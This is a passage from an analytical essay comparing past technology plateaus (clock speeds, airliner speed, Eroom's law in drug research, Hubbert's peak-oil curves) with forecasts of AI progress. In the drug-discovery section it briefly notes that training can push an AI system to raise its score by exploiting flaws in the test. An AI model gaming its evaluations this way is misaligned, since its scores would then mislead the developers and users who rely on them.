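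The industry also knew about the underlying problem, since Dennard's team had pointed out in 1974 that leakage does not scale. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, argues that engineers knew about the limit for years but were much less sure whether someone would find a way around it. That seems to me to fit the forecasts above, and it qualifies Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nothing in the data pointed to the end. Extrapolating clock speeds gave no warning, but plotting power against the limit of air cooling did, although it couldn't have ruled out a new kind of transistor.

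### Four measures that used to move together

Before 2004, all measures of progress rose quickly, so it hardly mattered which one people used. They have since diverged. In the table, single-thread performance is how fast a processor gets through one sequence of instructions, and throughput is the total work a chip does per second.

| Measure | Until the early 2000s | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every two years | From 221 million (Intel, 2002) to 208 billion (Nvidia, 2024), a doubling every 2.2 years |
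| Clock speed | Rose about 30% a year | Rose about 2% a year |
| Single-thread performance | Rose more than 50% a year for 16 years | Had slowed to 2–3% a year by the late 2010s |
| Total throughput | Rose with single-thread performance | Doubled about every two years on graphics processors |

The transistor comparison somewhat overstates recent progress, since Nvidia's B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined together. Counting only one of them gives a doubling every two and a half years. The cost per transistor also stopped falling in 2011, according to one consultancy's estimates, which the magazine Asterisk reproduced in 2023. Moore's original observation concerned the number of transistors at the lowest cost, and by that standard his law may have ended years ago.

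The standard record of single-thread performance is a chart by the computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson, which plots each year's highest score on a set of test programs. Hennessy (2020) used it to show the end of the single-processor era. The early rate in the table comes from the National Research Council, and the late rate comes from a post about the chart on the blog of Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. Over 16 years, growth of 50% a year multiplies performance by about 650, while growth of 2.5% a year multiplies it by about 1.5.

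Single-thread performance kept improving, though more slowly, because designers can still get more work out of each clock cycle, as Intel did with the Core 2 Duo in 2006. AMD claimed that its 2024 processor cores did 16% more work per cycle on average than its 2022 cores, or about 8% a year, with no increase in top clock speed. AMD chose the programs behind that figure, but it suggests that 2–3% a year was too low a forecast for the 2020s.

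### What more cores can and can't do

A single core becomes very inefficient when designers push it for speed. Built with the same kind of transistors, the Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast as Intel's 1989 i486 but would use 23 times the power. The National Research Council reports that, across the Intel processors between these two, power consumption grew in proportion to performance raised to an exponent of 1.73.

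Applied to slower cores, that relation explains the appeal of multicore chips. A core with half the performance needs only 30% of the power, so two such cores match the original's throughput at 60% of its power. If two cores together use as much power as the original, each can run at 67% of its speed, for 1.34 times the throughput. Sixteen cores can each run at 20%, for 3.2 times the throughput. These figures assume that the relation holds for cores that slow, and they exclude the power needed to move data between cores.

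The gain also depends on having work that the cores can share. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup when a fraction p of a job can be split evenly among n cores and the rest has to run on one:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one core, and 95 of those minutes are work that can be split among cores, so p = 0.95. With 16 cores, the part that can be split takes just under 6 minutes and the rest still takes 5. The total is about 11 minutes, a speedup of 9.1. With 64 cores, the speedup is 15.4. The job can't take less than 5 minutes on any number of cores, so the speedup never exceeds 20.

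The formula assumes that each new core is as fast as the old one. If the sixteen cores run at 20% of the original speed, as in the power calculation above, the speedup shrinks from 9.1 to about 1.8. This is why chip makers kept trying to improve single-thread performance rather than filling desktop chips with hundreds of slow cores.

Programmers also have to split the work between cores. Until about 2004, an old program would run much faster on a new computer without any changes. On a multicore chip, a program written as one sequence of instructions uses only one core. To use more, the programmer has to find parts that can run at the same time, make sure they don't overwrite each other's data, and limit the time they spend waiting for one another. For some jobs, no good way to split the work is known.

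### Graphics processors and neural networks

Graphics processors were first built for work that is easy to split. To draw a frame of a video game, a computer calculates the colours of millions of pixels, using much the same arithmetic for each. These calculations mostly don't depend on each other, so the parallel fraction p is close to 1. Designers could therefore build many simple arithmetic units, run them at moderate clock speeds, and leave out much of the circuitry that ordinary processors use to speed up a single sequence of instructions.

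Graphics processors gained more from Moore's law than single cores did. Doubling the number of transistors in a core raised its performance by only about 50%, a relation that Intel's engineers called Pollack's rule. Doubling the number of units in a graphics processor can double its throughput. After five doublings, the graphics processor's throughput can be 32 times higher, compared with about 7.6 times higher performance for the single core, before counting any difference in energy efficiency.

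Training a neural network turned out to be similar work. It mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result can be calculated separately. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables produces nearly 17 million entries, each of which needs 4,096 multiplications. The computer can also process many training examples at once. Researchers at the University of Toronto made the advantage clear in 2012, when they used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that easily beat its competitors.

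Amdahl's law also applies to training neural networks, but larger networks do not reach its limit as quickly. The law describes the speedup for a fixed amount of work, but developers who got more compute used it to train larger networks on more data, which mostly added work that can be split among processors. Some of the process stays sequential because each parameter update has to finish before the next one starts, and the processors must exchange results between updates.

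Memory has been a more serious obstacle. Asterisk reported that even the most efficient models spent 40% of their training time moving data to and from memory. If nothing else changed, infinitely fast arithmetic would make such a training run only 2.5 times as fast. Memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. The arithmetic figure implies a doubling about every 15 months, faster than the two years in the table, probably because it includes chips that gain speed by using less precise numbers. In the article's most pessimistic scenario, the memory bottleneck would slow the growth of compute enough to delay a "GPT-5" until 2040. OpenAI released a model of that name in 2025, though the name doesn't show how much compute was used to train it. The article also listed ways around the problem, such as algorithms that use memory less often. Still,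 extrapolating one bottleneck while holding everything else fixed worked about as badly as extrapolating clock speed.

### What the pivot restored

By 2011 the National Research Council had concluded that power would limit even parallel computers within a decade. It recommended chips designed for particular applications, which in older comparisons had been roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose ones. Both the warning and the advice have held up fairly well. Power is now a central constraint in chip design, and AI developers train their models on specialised hardware.

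Throughput has grown a lot anyway, though partly because buyers accepted chips that use more power. By Nvidia's specifications, its V100 of 2017 could perform 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and used 300 watts. The B200 of 2024 could perform about 2,250 trillion and used 1,000 watts. That is 18 times the throughput for 3.3 times the power, so throughput per watt rose by a factor of 5.4. On a logarithmic scale, about two fifths of the growth came from using more power per chip. Data centres with liquid cooling can keep increasing power per chip for a while, but phones and laptops can't.

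Narayanan and Kapoor were right that clock speeds abruptly stopped rising while experts were predicting speeds several times higher. But nearly all of the growth in AI compute came after that plateau, and it relied on the kind of chip that gained most from the move to parallel work. Someone who concluded in 2004 that computers had nearly finished improving would have been roughly right about programs that run as a single sequence of instructions, but badly wrong about neural networks.

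Continued progress after clock speeds stalled also depended on luck. The video game market had already funded the development of graphics processors, which happened to suit the mathematics of neural networks. If one method of improving AI stalls, developers may find another that works as well, and the recent shift towards models that reason at length before answering may be an example. The clock-speed case makes that more plausible, but it also suggests that a substitute may help much more with some tasks than with others.

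## Why airliners stopped getting faster

Aircraft speed was Narayanan and Kapoor's other example of a trend that stopped. The Douglas DC-3, which US airlines began flying in 1936, cruised at about 330 km/h. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 880 km/h. Cruising speed had grown by about 4.5% a year between the two, and at that rate airliners would have reached about 18,000 km/h by 2026.

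Engineers usually give these speeds as Mach numbers, which are multiples of the speed of sound, about 1,060 km/h in the cold air at cruising altitude. The 707 flew at Mach 0.80 to 0.85, depending on how much fuel the operator was willing to burn. The Boeing 747 of 1970 and the Boeing 787 of 2011 both cruise at about Mach 0.85, while the smaller jets that fly most short routes cruise at about Mach 0.78. The plateau for ordinary airliners therefore began in 1958. Narayanan and Kapoor's date of the 1970s fits Concorde and the air-speed record better.

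### The cost of flying near the speed of sound

Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so at around Mach 0.8 some of it is already moving faster than sound, although the aircraft is not. Shock waves form there and drag climbs steeply. Designers can delay the rise in drag by sweeping the wings back, as Boeing did on the 707, or by shaping the wing's cross-section to weaken the shocks. They have used much of the gain from better cross-sections to save fuel, by building thicker, lighter and less swept wings, and little of it to fly faster.

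The effect on range follows from a short calculation. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so the thrust an aircraft needs is its weight divided by its ratio of lift to drag, L/D. If the engines burn a weight c of fuel per hour for each unit of thrust, the aircraft burns c · W / (L/D) an hour, where W is its weight. It gets lighter as it burns fuel and then needs less thrust. Adding up the distance covered as the weight falls from W0 to W1 gives the Breguet range equation:

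R = (V/c) · (L/D) · ln(W0/W1)

Here R is the distance flown and V is the speed. A faster aircraft covers more ground for each hour of fuel. Flying faster reduces L/D only slightly below the drag rise, but sharply above it. The most fuel-efficient speed for a jet is therefore just below the drag rise, which is where airliners have stayed.

The next table applies the equation to three aircraft, using rounded estimates for cruising flight. The last column shows how much fuel each aircraft must burn, as a share of its weight, to cruise 6,000 km, roughly an Atlantic crossing.

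| Aircraft | V (km/h) | c (per hour) | L/D | Weight burned over 6,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde (1976) | 2,150 | 1.2 | 7 | 38% |
| Boeing 747 (1970) | 900 | 0.63 | 17 | 22% |
| Boeing 787 (2011) | 900 | 0.52 | 20 | 16% |

Concorde's engines burned more fuel per unit of thrust than the 747's, but it flew so much faster that its ratio of speed to fuel consumption (V/c) was still about 25% better. Its lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) was worse, because an aircraft flying above Mach 1 creates shock waves that add drag. The weight of the fuel also limited how many passengers it could carry. A hundred passengers and their bags weigh about 10 tonnes, and Concorde weighed up to 185 tonnes at take-off.

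Subsonic engines then caught up on V/c. An engine's thrust is the mass of air it moves multiplied by the speed it adds to that air, but the energy it leaves in the exhaust grows with the square of the added speed. An engine that moves four times as much air and adds a quarter of the speed gives the same thrust and wastes a quarter as much energy. High-bypass engines, which the 747 introduced to airliners, do this with a large fan that sends most of the air around the engine's core. Concorde's designers had rejected fan engines because the wider front would have caused too much drag at supersonic speed. Supersonic aircraft could therefore hardly use the most important improvement in jet engines since the 1960s.

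Airlines have twice turned down a smaller increase in speed. Convair designed the 990, which entered service in 1962, to fly faster than the 707, but sold only 37. In 2001 Boeing proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98 and burned about as much fuel per passenger as existing jets. Airlines preferred to use the same new technology to burn about 20% less fuel at the old speed. Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser at the end of 2002 and built the 787.

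### Concorde and its customers

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962 at an estimated cost of £70 million. By 1976 they had spent between £1.5 billion and £2.1 billion, and inflation explains only part of the difference. The manufacturers advertised a market for 350 aircraft. When Concorde first flew in 1969, airlines held non-binding options on 74. The manufacturers built 20, and 14 of them went into service with the two countries' own airlines.

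Concorde performed as its designers had promised. It cruised at Mach 2, the limit of what its aluminium skin could stand, and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours instead of seven or eight. But it used much more fuel per passenger than subsonic airliners. A full Concorde flew 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon, compared with 33.3 for the 707 and 46.4 for the 747. Over the 3,450 miles from London to New York, Concorde therefore used about 218 gallons a seat and the 747 about 74 (roughly 830 and 280 litres, if these are US gallons). American airlines paid around 12 cents a gallon for jet fuel in early 1973 and about a dollar in 1981, so the extra fuel comes to about $17 a seat at the 1973 price and $144 at the 1981 price.

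The British committee that studied supersonic airliners in the 1950s concluded that they would be about as economical as existing jets, as long as fuel remained a small part of operating costs. That comparison was out of date before Concorde carried a passenger. Concorde needed about twice as much fuel per seat as the 707 and nearly three times as much as the 747. Boeing had also expected supersonic aircraft to take over long-distance passenger travel, so it put the 747's cockpit above the main deck to let the nose open for freight. But Britain's Treasury warned in 1962 that the project would not pay and that the industry habitually underestimated its costs.

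At least twelve airlines cancelled their options on Concorde between June 1972 and June 1973, before the oil crisis began that October. These dates don't fit well with the common view that the crisis caused Concorde's failure. Noise over land can't be the whole explanation either, since Pan Am and TWA both cancelled in January 1973 despite having busy routes over the Atlantic. The 747 was already in service by then. High fuel prices later weakened Concorde's already poor commercial case and helped to end plans for a longer-range version.

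The rival programmes did no better. Congress stopped funding Boeing's larger and faster 2707 in 1971, before Boeing had completed a prototype. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. British Airways eventually made a profit on Concorde by selling it as a luxury, which shows that some travellers would pay for speed. But two governments had covered the development costs, and a market served by seven aircraft was too small to justify designing a successor. After Concorde's last commercial flight in October 2003, the top speed available to airline passengers fell by more than half.

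### The overland ban and its revision

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission. A supersonic aircraft's shock waves merge on the way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency limited speed instead of noise. Manufacturers therefore had little commercial reason to make booms quieter, because the ban applied however quiet the aircraft was. The FAA also proposed noise limits for take-off and landing in 1990, but withdrew them in 1994 for lack of research.

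An executive order of June 2025 told the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency signed its proposal almost seven months late, on 30 June 2026. Under the proposal, airlines could fly at any speed if the boom raises the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with around 2 pounds for Concorde. The proposal doesn't cover noise at take-off and landing, which needs another rule, and the order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would also open the way for overland flights, but it was still pending in the Senate that summer, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

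The first flights under the new rule would rely on a technique called Mach cutoff, according to the aviation news service AIN (2026). Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold, so a sonic boom bends upwards as it descends into the warmer air near the ground. If the aircraft isn't flying too fast, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, flew its small XB-1 demonstrator past Mach 1 in January 2025 and used the technique in a flight that February.

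Mach cutoff allows only a modest gain in speed. In still air, the aircraft must fly slower than the speed of sound at ground level, which is about 1.15 times the speed of sound at cruising altitude. Over 4,000 km of cruising across the United States, Mach 1.15 would save about 70 minutes compared with Mach 0.85, but shock waves add the most drag in this range of speeds. The FAA's estimate of the benefits doesn't settle whether airlines would pay for that, because the only savings the FAA quantified were $2.4 million in the cost of processing flight permissions.

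NASA built the X-59 to try to fly faster than that quietly. Its shape is meant to keep the shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground hear a thump. It first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026, at about Mach 1.1, but booms from the fighter escorting it drowned out any sound it made (NASA, 2026). A cockpit display that NASA (2026) published in October showed it at Mach 1.53. *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency took ownership of the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin, in November, with the acoustic tests still to come. After those tests, NASA plans to fly it over several towns and ask residents what they heard.

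If these efforts succeed, they will remove the legal obstacle to supersonic travel over land, but they won't do much to reduce fuel use, which was enough to put airlines off Concorde even on routes over the sea.

### The air-speed record

The air-speed record is a separate series, and military budgets paid for most of it. Astral Codex Ten describes it as a succession of technologies ending with ramjets, which reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, after which nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. That speed matches the record of 3,530 km/h set in July 1976 by an American spy plane, the Lockheed SR-71, which no crewed jet has officially beaten.

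Calling the SR-71's engines ramjets is wrong, or at least simplified. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its forward speed to squeeze the incoming air. The SR-71 had turbojets, which do have compressors, with tubes that carried some of the air around the later compressor stages at high speed. People sometimes liken them to ramjets because the aircraft's air intakes and nozzles produced much of the thrust near its top speed. But the compressor kept turning, and pilots had to keep the air entering it below 427°C, which in practice set the aircraft's maximum speed. Lockheed's X-7, an uncrewed test vehicle with real ramjets, had exceeded Mach 4 in the 1950s.

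The X-15, a crewed rocket plane, reached 7,274 km/h in October 1967, twice the speed of the SR-71's record nine years later. It isn't in the same series because the record is for aircraft that take off under their own power, and a bomber carried the X-15 into the air.

These corrections weaken one part of Alexander's argument and support another. He writes that a smart engineer could have worked out the limit of ramjets, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step. An engineer who calculated that limit in 1976 would have put it well above 3,500 km/h and wrongly expected the record to keep rising. The economist would have been right, because satellites could photograph much of what the SR-71 photographed, and no other customer needed a faster jet enough to pay for one.

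### What airlines bought instead

Aviation kept improving after cruising speeds stopped rising. The average new jet of 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than that of 1968. After inflation, American fares have fallen by roughly half since the late 1970s, partly because the government stopped setting them in 1978. The risk of dying on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, halving about every nine years. Measured by safety rather than speed, aviation shows one of the longest exponential trends in transport.

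The value of extra speed also shrinks as speed rises. On a 5,500 km journey, going from the DC-3's speed to the 707's saves more than ten hours in the air. Going from the 707's speed to Concorde's saves less than four, and doubling Concorde's speed would save little more than one. Faster planes also don't shorten the time passengers spend getting to the airport and waiting. Because of the physics, each step was harder to engineer than the one before, so costs rose as the benefit fell, and airlines decided that going faster cost too much.

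AI capability could level off in the same way if developers used better methods mainly to make existing abilities cheaper, as aircraft designers used better wings to save fuel. Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about cost pushing developers towards smaller models gives this idea some support. A chart of past capability would give little warning of such a plateau. Evidence of what customers pay for would be more useful, but only if it consists of purchases, because airlines' free options on Concorde made demand look far stronger than it was.

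## Falling research productivity in drug discovery

Drug companies paid a rising price for new medicines for sixty years, whereas airlines refused to pay the rising price of speed. "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research and development spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. The paper named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

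Research productivity halved about 6.7 times in sixty years, a roughly hundredfold fall, which matches the figure Scannell gives in a later essay for the OECD. This means the cost of a new drug rose by about 8% a year. By 2010 it had reached $2.17 billion, including the cost of failures, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, so the trend implies a cost of about $21 million in 1950.

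In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found very little trend in the number of drug approvals since 1970, and 2014 and 2015 were among the best years. Drugs approved per dollar fell because research spending grew exponentially while approvals stayed nearly flat.

### Four explanations

Scannell's team called their first explanation the "better than the Beatles" problem. It would be hard to sell new pop songs if each had to be better than the Beatles and the Beatles' records were free. New drugs similarly compete with cheap generic versions of earlier successes, so companies move on to diseases that have no good treatment, which are often hard to treat.

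The second explanation was that regulators became more cautious. Congress tightened the rules for approval in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and later scandals led to more requirements, which officials rarely relaxed. Scannell said in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that he might now rename this cause, since regulators probably reflect what society will tolerate. Greater caution can't explain the whole trend, because the decline was already under way in the 1950s.

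Third, companies tended to respond to problems by adding money and staff. Returns on drug research were unusually high from at least the 1960s until about 2000, and a big budget was a sign of status. If a company doubles its budget and discovers no more drugs than before, its measured productivity halves, even though drugs are no harder to find. As with Christensen's disk drives, the productivity curve partly reflects managers' decisions.

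The last explanation was that companies overestimated brute-force screening, in which machines test huge collections of compounds against a protein thought to matter in a disease. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, yet around 90% of the projects that reach human trials still fail. Scannell regards all four explanations as broadly right for the years up to 2010, but most of his later work was on this one.

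### When a better test beats more tests

Companies test compounds on cells, tissues or animals and take the best performers forward, because they can't test thousands of compounds on patients. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) calculated how much the quality of these laboratory models matters. They define a model's predictive validity as the correlation, ρ, between compounds' laboratory scores and their results on a more definitive test, ultimately in patients. The laboratory ranking matches the one patient trials would give when ρ = 1 and is no better than chance when ρ = 0.

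In the simplest version of their mathematics, each compound has a laboratory score y and a clinical result, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The two follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A compound works if its clinical result is at least r. It follows that

chance that a compound with score y works = 1 − Φ((r − ρy) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

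Screening more compounds raises y slowly, because the best of a larger collection scores only a little higher. The cut-off for the top 1 in 10,000 is 3.72 standard deviations above average, and for the top 1 in a million it is 4.75, so screening a hundred times as many compounds raises the score by 28%. Because the formula multiplies y by ρ, raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.4, a 33% increase, improves the result slightly more.

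The table applies the formula to a compound that only just makes the cut-off.

| Share of all compounds that would work | ρ | Chance of success, top 1 in 10,000 | Chance of success, top 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 10% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 18% | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 2% | 51% |

When 1 compound in 100 would work, the small gain in correlation helps slightly more than the hundredfold increase in screening. When good compounds are very rare, extra screening achieves a great deal with an excellent laboratory model but little with a poor one. Scannell and Bosley found that over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation, ρ, by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many compounds. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise.

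In one model of drug screening, one compound in ten is good enough, and a company puts compounds through four tests in a row, each time keeping only those that score in the top tenth. If every test has a correlation of 0.9 with a compound's true quality and with the other tests, the company screens 22 compounds for every good one it finds, and 91% of the compounds that pass all four tests are good. If the correlations are 0.3, it has to screen about 739 for every good one, and only 48% of those that pass are good.

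This mathematics shows that a modest decline in the quality of laboratory models could cancel out huge gains in speed, but it explains Eroom's law only if such a decline actually happened. Scannell and Bosley propose that good models lead to good drugs, which make the models redundant, and research then moves to diseases whose models are poor. They criticize the usual claim that researchers have picked the "low-hanging fruit", partly because it tends to be circular: the only evidence that the remaining drugs are harder to find is that research has become less productive. Their own hypothesis at least includes a reason why earlier drugs were easier to find, which is that the models were better. But it is hard to test, because companies take too few compounds from the laboratory into patients for anyone to measure ρ precisely.

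The history gives it some support. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist James Black's team looked for drugs to reduce stomach acid, partly by testing compounds in live animals. They could test very few compounds this way, but each experiment showed both potency and side effects. Companies later optimised compounds for how tightly they bound to a single protein, and often discovered too late that these compounds were useless as medicines.

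Incentives also favour quantity. Managers can count the compounds they screen, but they can only make an educated guess about the validity of a disease model. A company that pays for a better model may also help its competitors, who can copy the drug target once the company publishes early trial results.

### After 2010

The trend behind Eroom's law had probably broken by the time Scannell's team published it, two years after their last data point. "Breaking Eroom's Law" (Ringel and colleagues, 2020) analysed the following decade and found that costs appeared to have stabilised, according to an investment firm's podcast (Pande, Richardson and Conde, *Journal Club*, 2020). The turn came earlier in the figures from Bloom and colleagues. Research productivity in new drugs fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down fivefold from 1970.

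More recent accounts disagree about whether the decline has continued. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* reports around 50 approvals a year and cites Scannell for the claim that the decline has steadily continued. But Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010, without starting to rise. His own statement is the better guide to his findings. Flat productivity is still a large departure from Eroom's law, which would have cut productivity by a further factor of three over another fifteen years. The company Molecule notes on its blog that the 2012 team had speculated that the law would not hold in the coming years.

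Scannell and Bosley attribute the improvement to better models of certain cancers and of rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Drugs for such diseases often have few patients, so a count of approvals may overstate recent progress. It can also understate progress, because a GLP-1 drug, one of the new treatments for obesity and diabetes, counts no more than any other. Scannell says that financial returns, by contrast, began to decline around 2000 and have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years, though the GLP-1 drugs may have brought a small recovery.

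How to measure research spending is also open to dispute. Riccaboni (2012), in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, notes that the input can be a company's total R&D spending or its spending on particular projects. He also charts the capitalised cost of a drug, which includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At 10% a year, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $259 million, so longer trials raise a drug's capitalised cost even if the company pays no more for them. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the wages of skilled workers instead of adjusting for general inflation, and their spending data leave out research that foreign companies do outside the United States. These choices affect the size of the decline more than its direction.

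Scannell doubts that AI will transform this record quickly. He considers the tools incredibly useful but asks why they should raise overall productivity when sequencing and other huge improvements did not. He says that an AI trained on results from poor biological models will only produce wrong answers faster. He is more hopeful about companies that start with realistic biology and use AI to get more out of it, the combination of quality and quantity in the table's bottom row.

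### Research effort in other fields

Bloom and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing R&D spending by a skilled worker's wage. Many economic theories assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

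The assumption fails badly for Moore's law. Transistor counts grew by a steady 35% a year (continuously compounded) from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold (more than 18-fold in the version Bloom and colleagues published in 2020). The industry-wide increase was between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on which research counts as relevant. The 18-fold increase would shrink to about 9-fold if researchers duplicate each other's work so much that doubling their number raises output by only 68%.

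Research productivity has also fallen in most of the other cases. Research aimed at better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew no faster. Across the whole US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. For cotton, however, research productivity rose slightly if work on pesticides and herbicides is included.

Cancer research is the most interesting case for S-curve theory because the analysis relates results to effort, as Foster's did. The years of life saved per published clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Foster described the same rise and fall, though publications are only a rough measure of effort.

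These declines depend on treating steady percentage growth as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls that baseline odd, since each doubling of transistor density is a far larger absolute step than the last. The objection has force because, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors that each doubling added to a chip grew about three-million-fold over the period. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity therefore rose more than 100,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. The objection doesn't apply to their result for drugs, which is based on the number of approvals and not on percentage growth, so the fivefold fall in drugs is in that sense worse than the 18-fold fall in chips.

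### How far AI resembles drug discovery

AI scaling also needs exponentially growing input for steady output, as its power law implies. The cost of a new drug took sixty years to rise a hundredfold. AI compute would take only four years if it grew tenfold every two years, so developers would reach any limit on budgets much sooner. But falling research productivity doesn't by itself predict a plateau. Chip makers kept Moore's law going for more than four decades while its research cost rose 18-fold, because the market for chips grew too. In contrast, drug companies' returns fell until further spending increases were hard to justify.

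AI developers also rely on poor proxies, choosing between models and methods with benchmarks that only partly predict usefulness, much as drug companies rely on mice. If Scannell and Bosley's mathematics applies to AI, brute force should work best where successes are rare and the test is nearly perfect, as when a program can check a mathematical proof. It should help much less with tasks such as planning research, where no easy test of quality exists. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the measures which accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

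AI developers have a harder problem than drug developers in one respect. Testing a compound doesn't change it, but training changes an AI system in whatever way raises its score, including ways that exploit flaws in the test. The correlation between score and usefulness can therefore fall during training, whereas Scannell and Bosley hold it fixed.

AI developers can discover a bad proxy much faster, however. A drug company may wait years for human trials to show that an animal model was a poor guide. An AI developer can release a system, learn within weeks whether customers find it as good as its scores suggested, and change the tests if they don't. This advantage is smaller for work whose value takes years to emerge, such as basic research.

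The measures of output differ even more. A drug approval is a yes-or-no event, and the standard for it rises as existing drugs improve and regulators demand more evidence. Measures of AI capability such as the time horizon have no rising standard. The AI equivalent of Eroom's law would be the number of major models released each year divided by the money spent on them. By that measure, AI research has become much less productive since 2020, although each new model can do far more than the models it replaced.

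## Peak oil forecasts and the shale reversal

Unlike drug companies, which have no good estimate of how many useful medicines are left to find, oil companies had estimates of how much oil was left. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, used these estimates to forecast when production would begin to fall. Hubbert (1956) reasoned in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* that the ground holds a fixed amount of oil, so output can't grow forever. People later used the term "peak oil" for the idea that output rises to a maximum and then falls permanently as the oil runs out.

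US crude output grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930. After such rapid growth, a long history of production makes supplies look safer than they are. American producers took 80 years to extract the first half of the oil they had produced by 1955, but only 16 to extract the second.

Hubbert therefore worked backwards from the total amount of oil that producers would ever recover. On a graph of annual output against time, the area under the curve is the amount of oil produced. The curve has to start and end at zero, and its area can't exceed that total. For the United States he put the total at 150 billion barrels, including 20 billion offshore. Each rectangle on his graph paper represented 25 billion barrels, so the area under the whole curve could cover at most six rectangles. Production up to 1955 covered a little over two.

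Output was still rising, and Hubbert had to leave enough oil for a long decline because old fields empty slowly, so he had little choice but to put the peak at about 1965. A rough check gives the same date. If output peaks when half the oil is gone, producers had 22.5 billion barrels left to extract before the peak, which is about nine years' output at the 1955 rate.

He also drew a second curve in case his total was too low by 50 billion barrels, the equivalent of eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field. Raising the total by a third, to 200 billion barrels, delayed the peak by only five years, to about 1970. For the world, he assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a maximum production rate two and a half times that of 1956, which put the peak at about 2000.

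### Reading the total off the production data

In 1956 Hubbert drew his curves by hand and took the totals from geological surveys. He later adopted the logistic curve, whose slope at any time is

dQ/dt = aQ(1 − Q/U)

Here Q is all the oil produced so far, the ceiling U is the total that producers will ever recover, and a is the initial growth rate. The slope is annual output, so output traces a bell shape and peaks at the inflection point, when Q is half of U. If P stands for annual output, dividing both sides by Q gives

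P/Q = a − (a/U)Q

This is the equation of a straight line. A forecaster plots annual output divided by cumulative output (P/Q) against cumulative output (Q), draws a line through the points and extends it until P/Q reaches zero, where Q equals U. The forecaster can therefore estimate the ceiling from the production record, without geological data.

However, the extension can be long, which makes the result sensitive to small changes in the data. Suppose a region produced 1.92 billion barrels in the year its cumulative output reached 40 billion, 2.52 billion at 60 billion, and 2.88 billion at 80 billion. Annual output was then 4.8%, 4.2% and 3.6% of cumulative output, and the line through these points reaches zero at 200 billion barrels. The table shows how changing only the last year's output affects the best-fitting line.

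| Output in the last year (billion barrels) | P/Q in that year | Estimated U (billion barrels) | Years until the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.59 (10% lower) | 3.24% | 165 | 1 |
| 2.88 | 3.60% | 200 | 7 |
| 3.17 (10% higher) | 3.96% | 266 | 15 |

One unusual year would matter less in a longer record, but several high or low years in a row would matter about as much as one does in a short record. A recession, a war or a change in regulation could easily raise or lower output by 10%.

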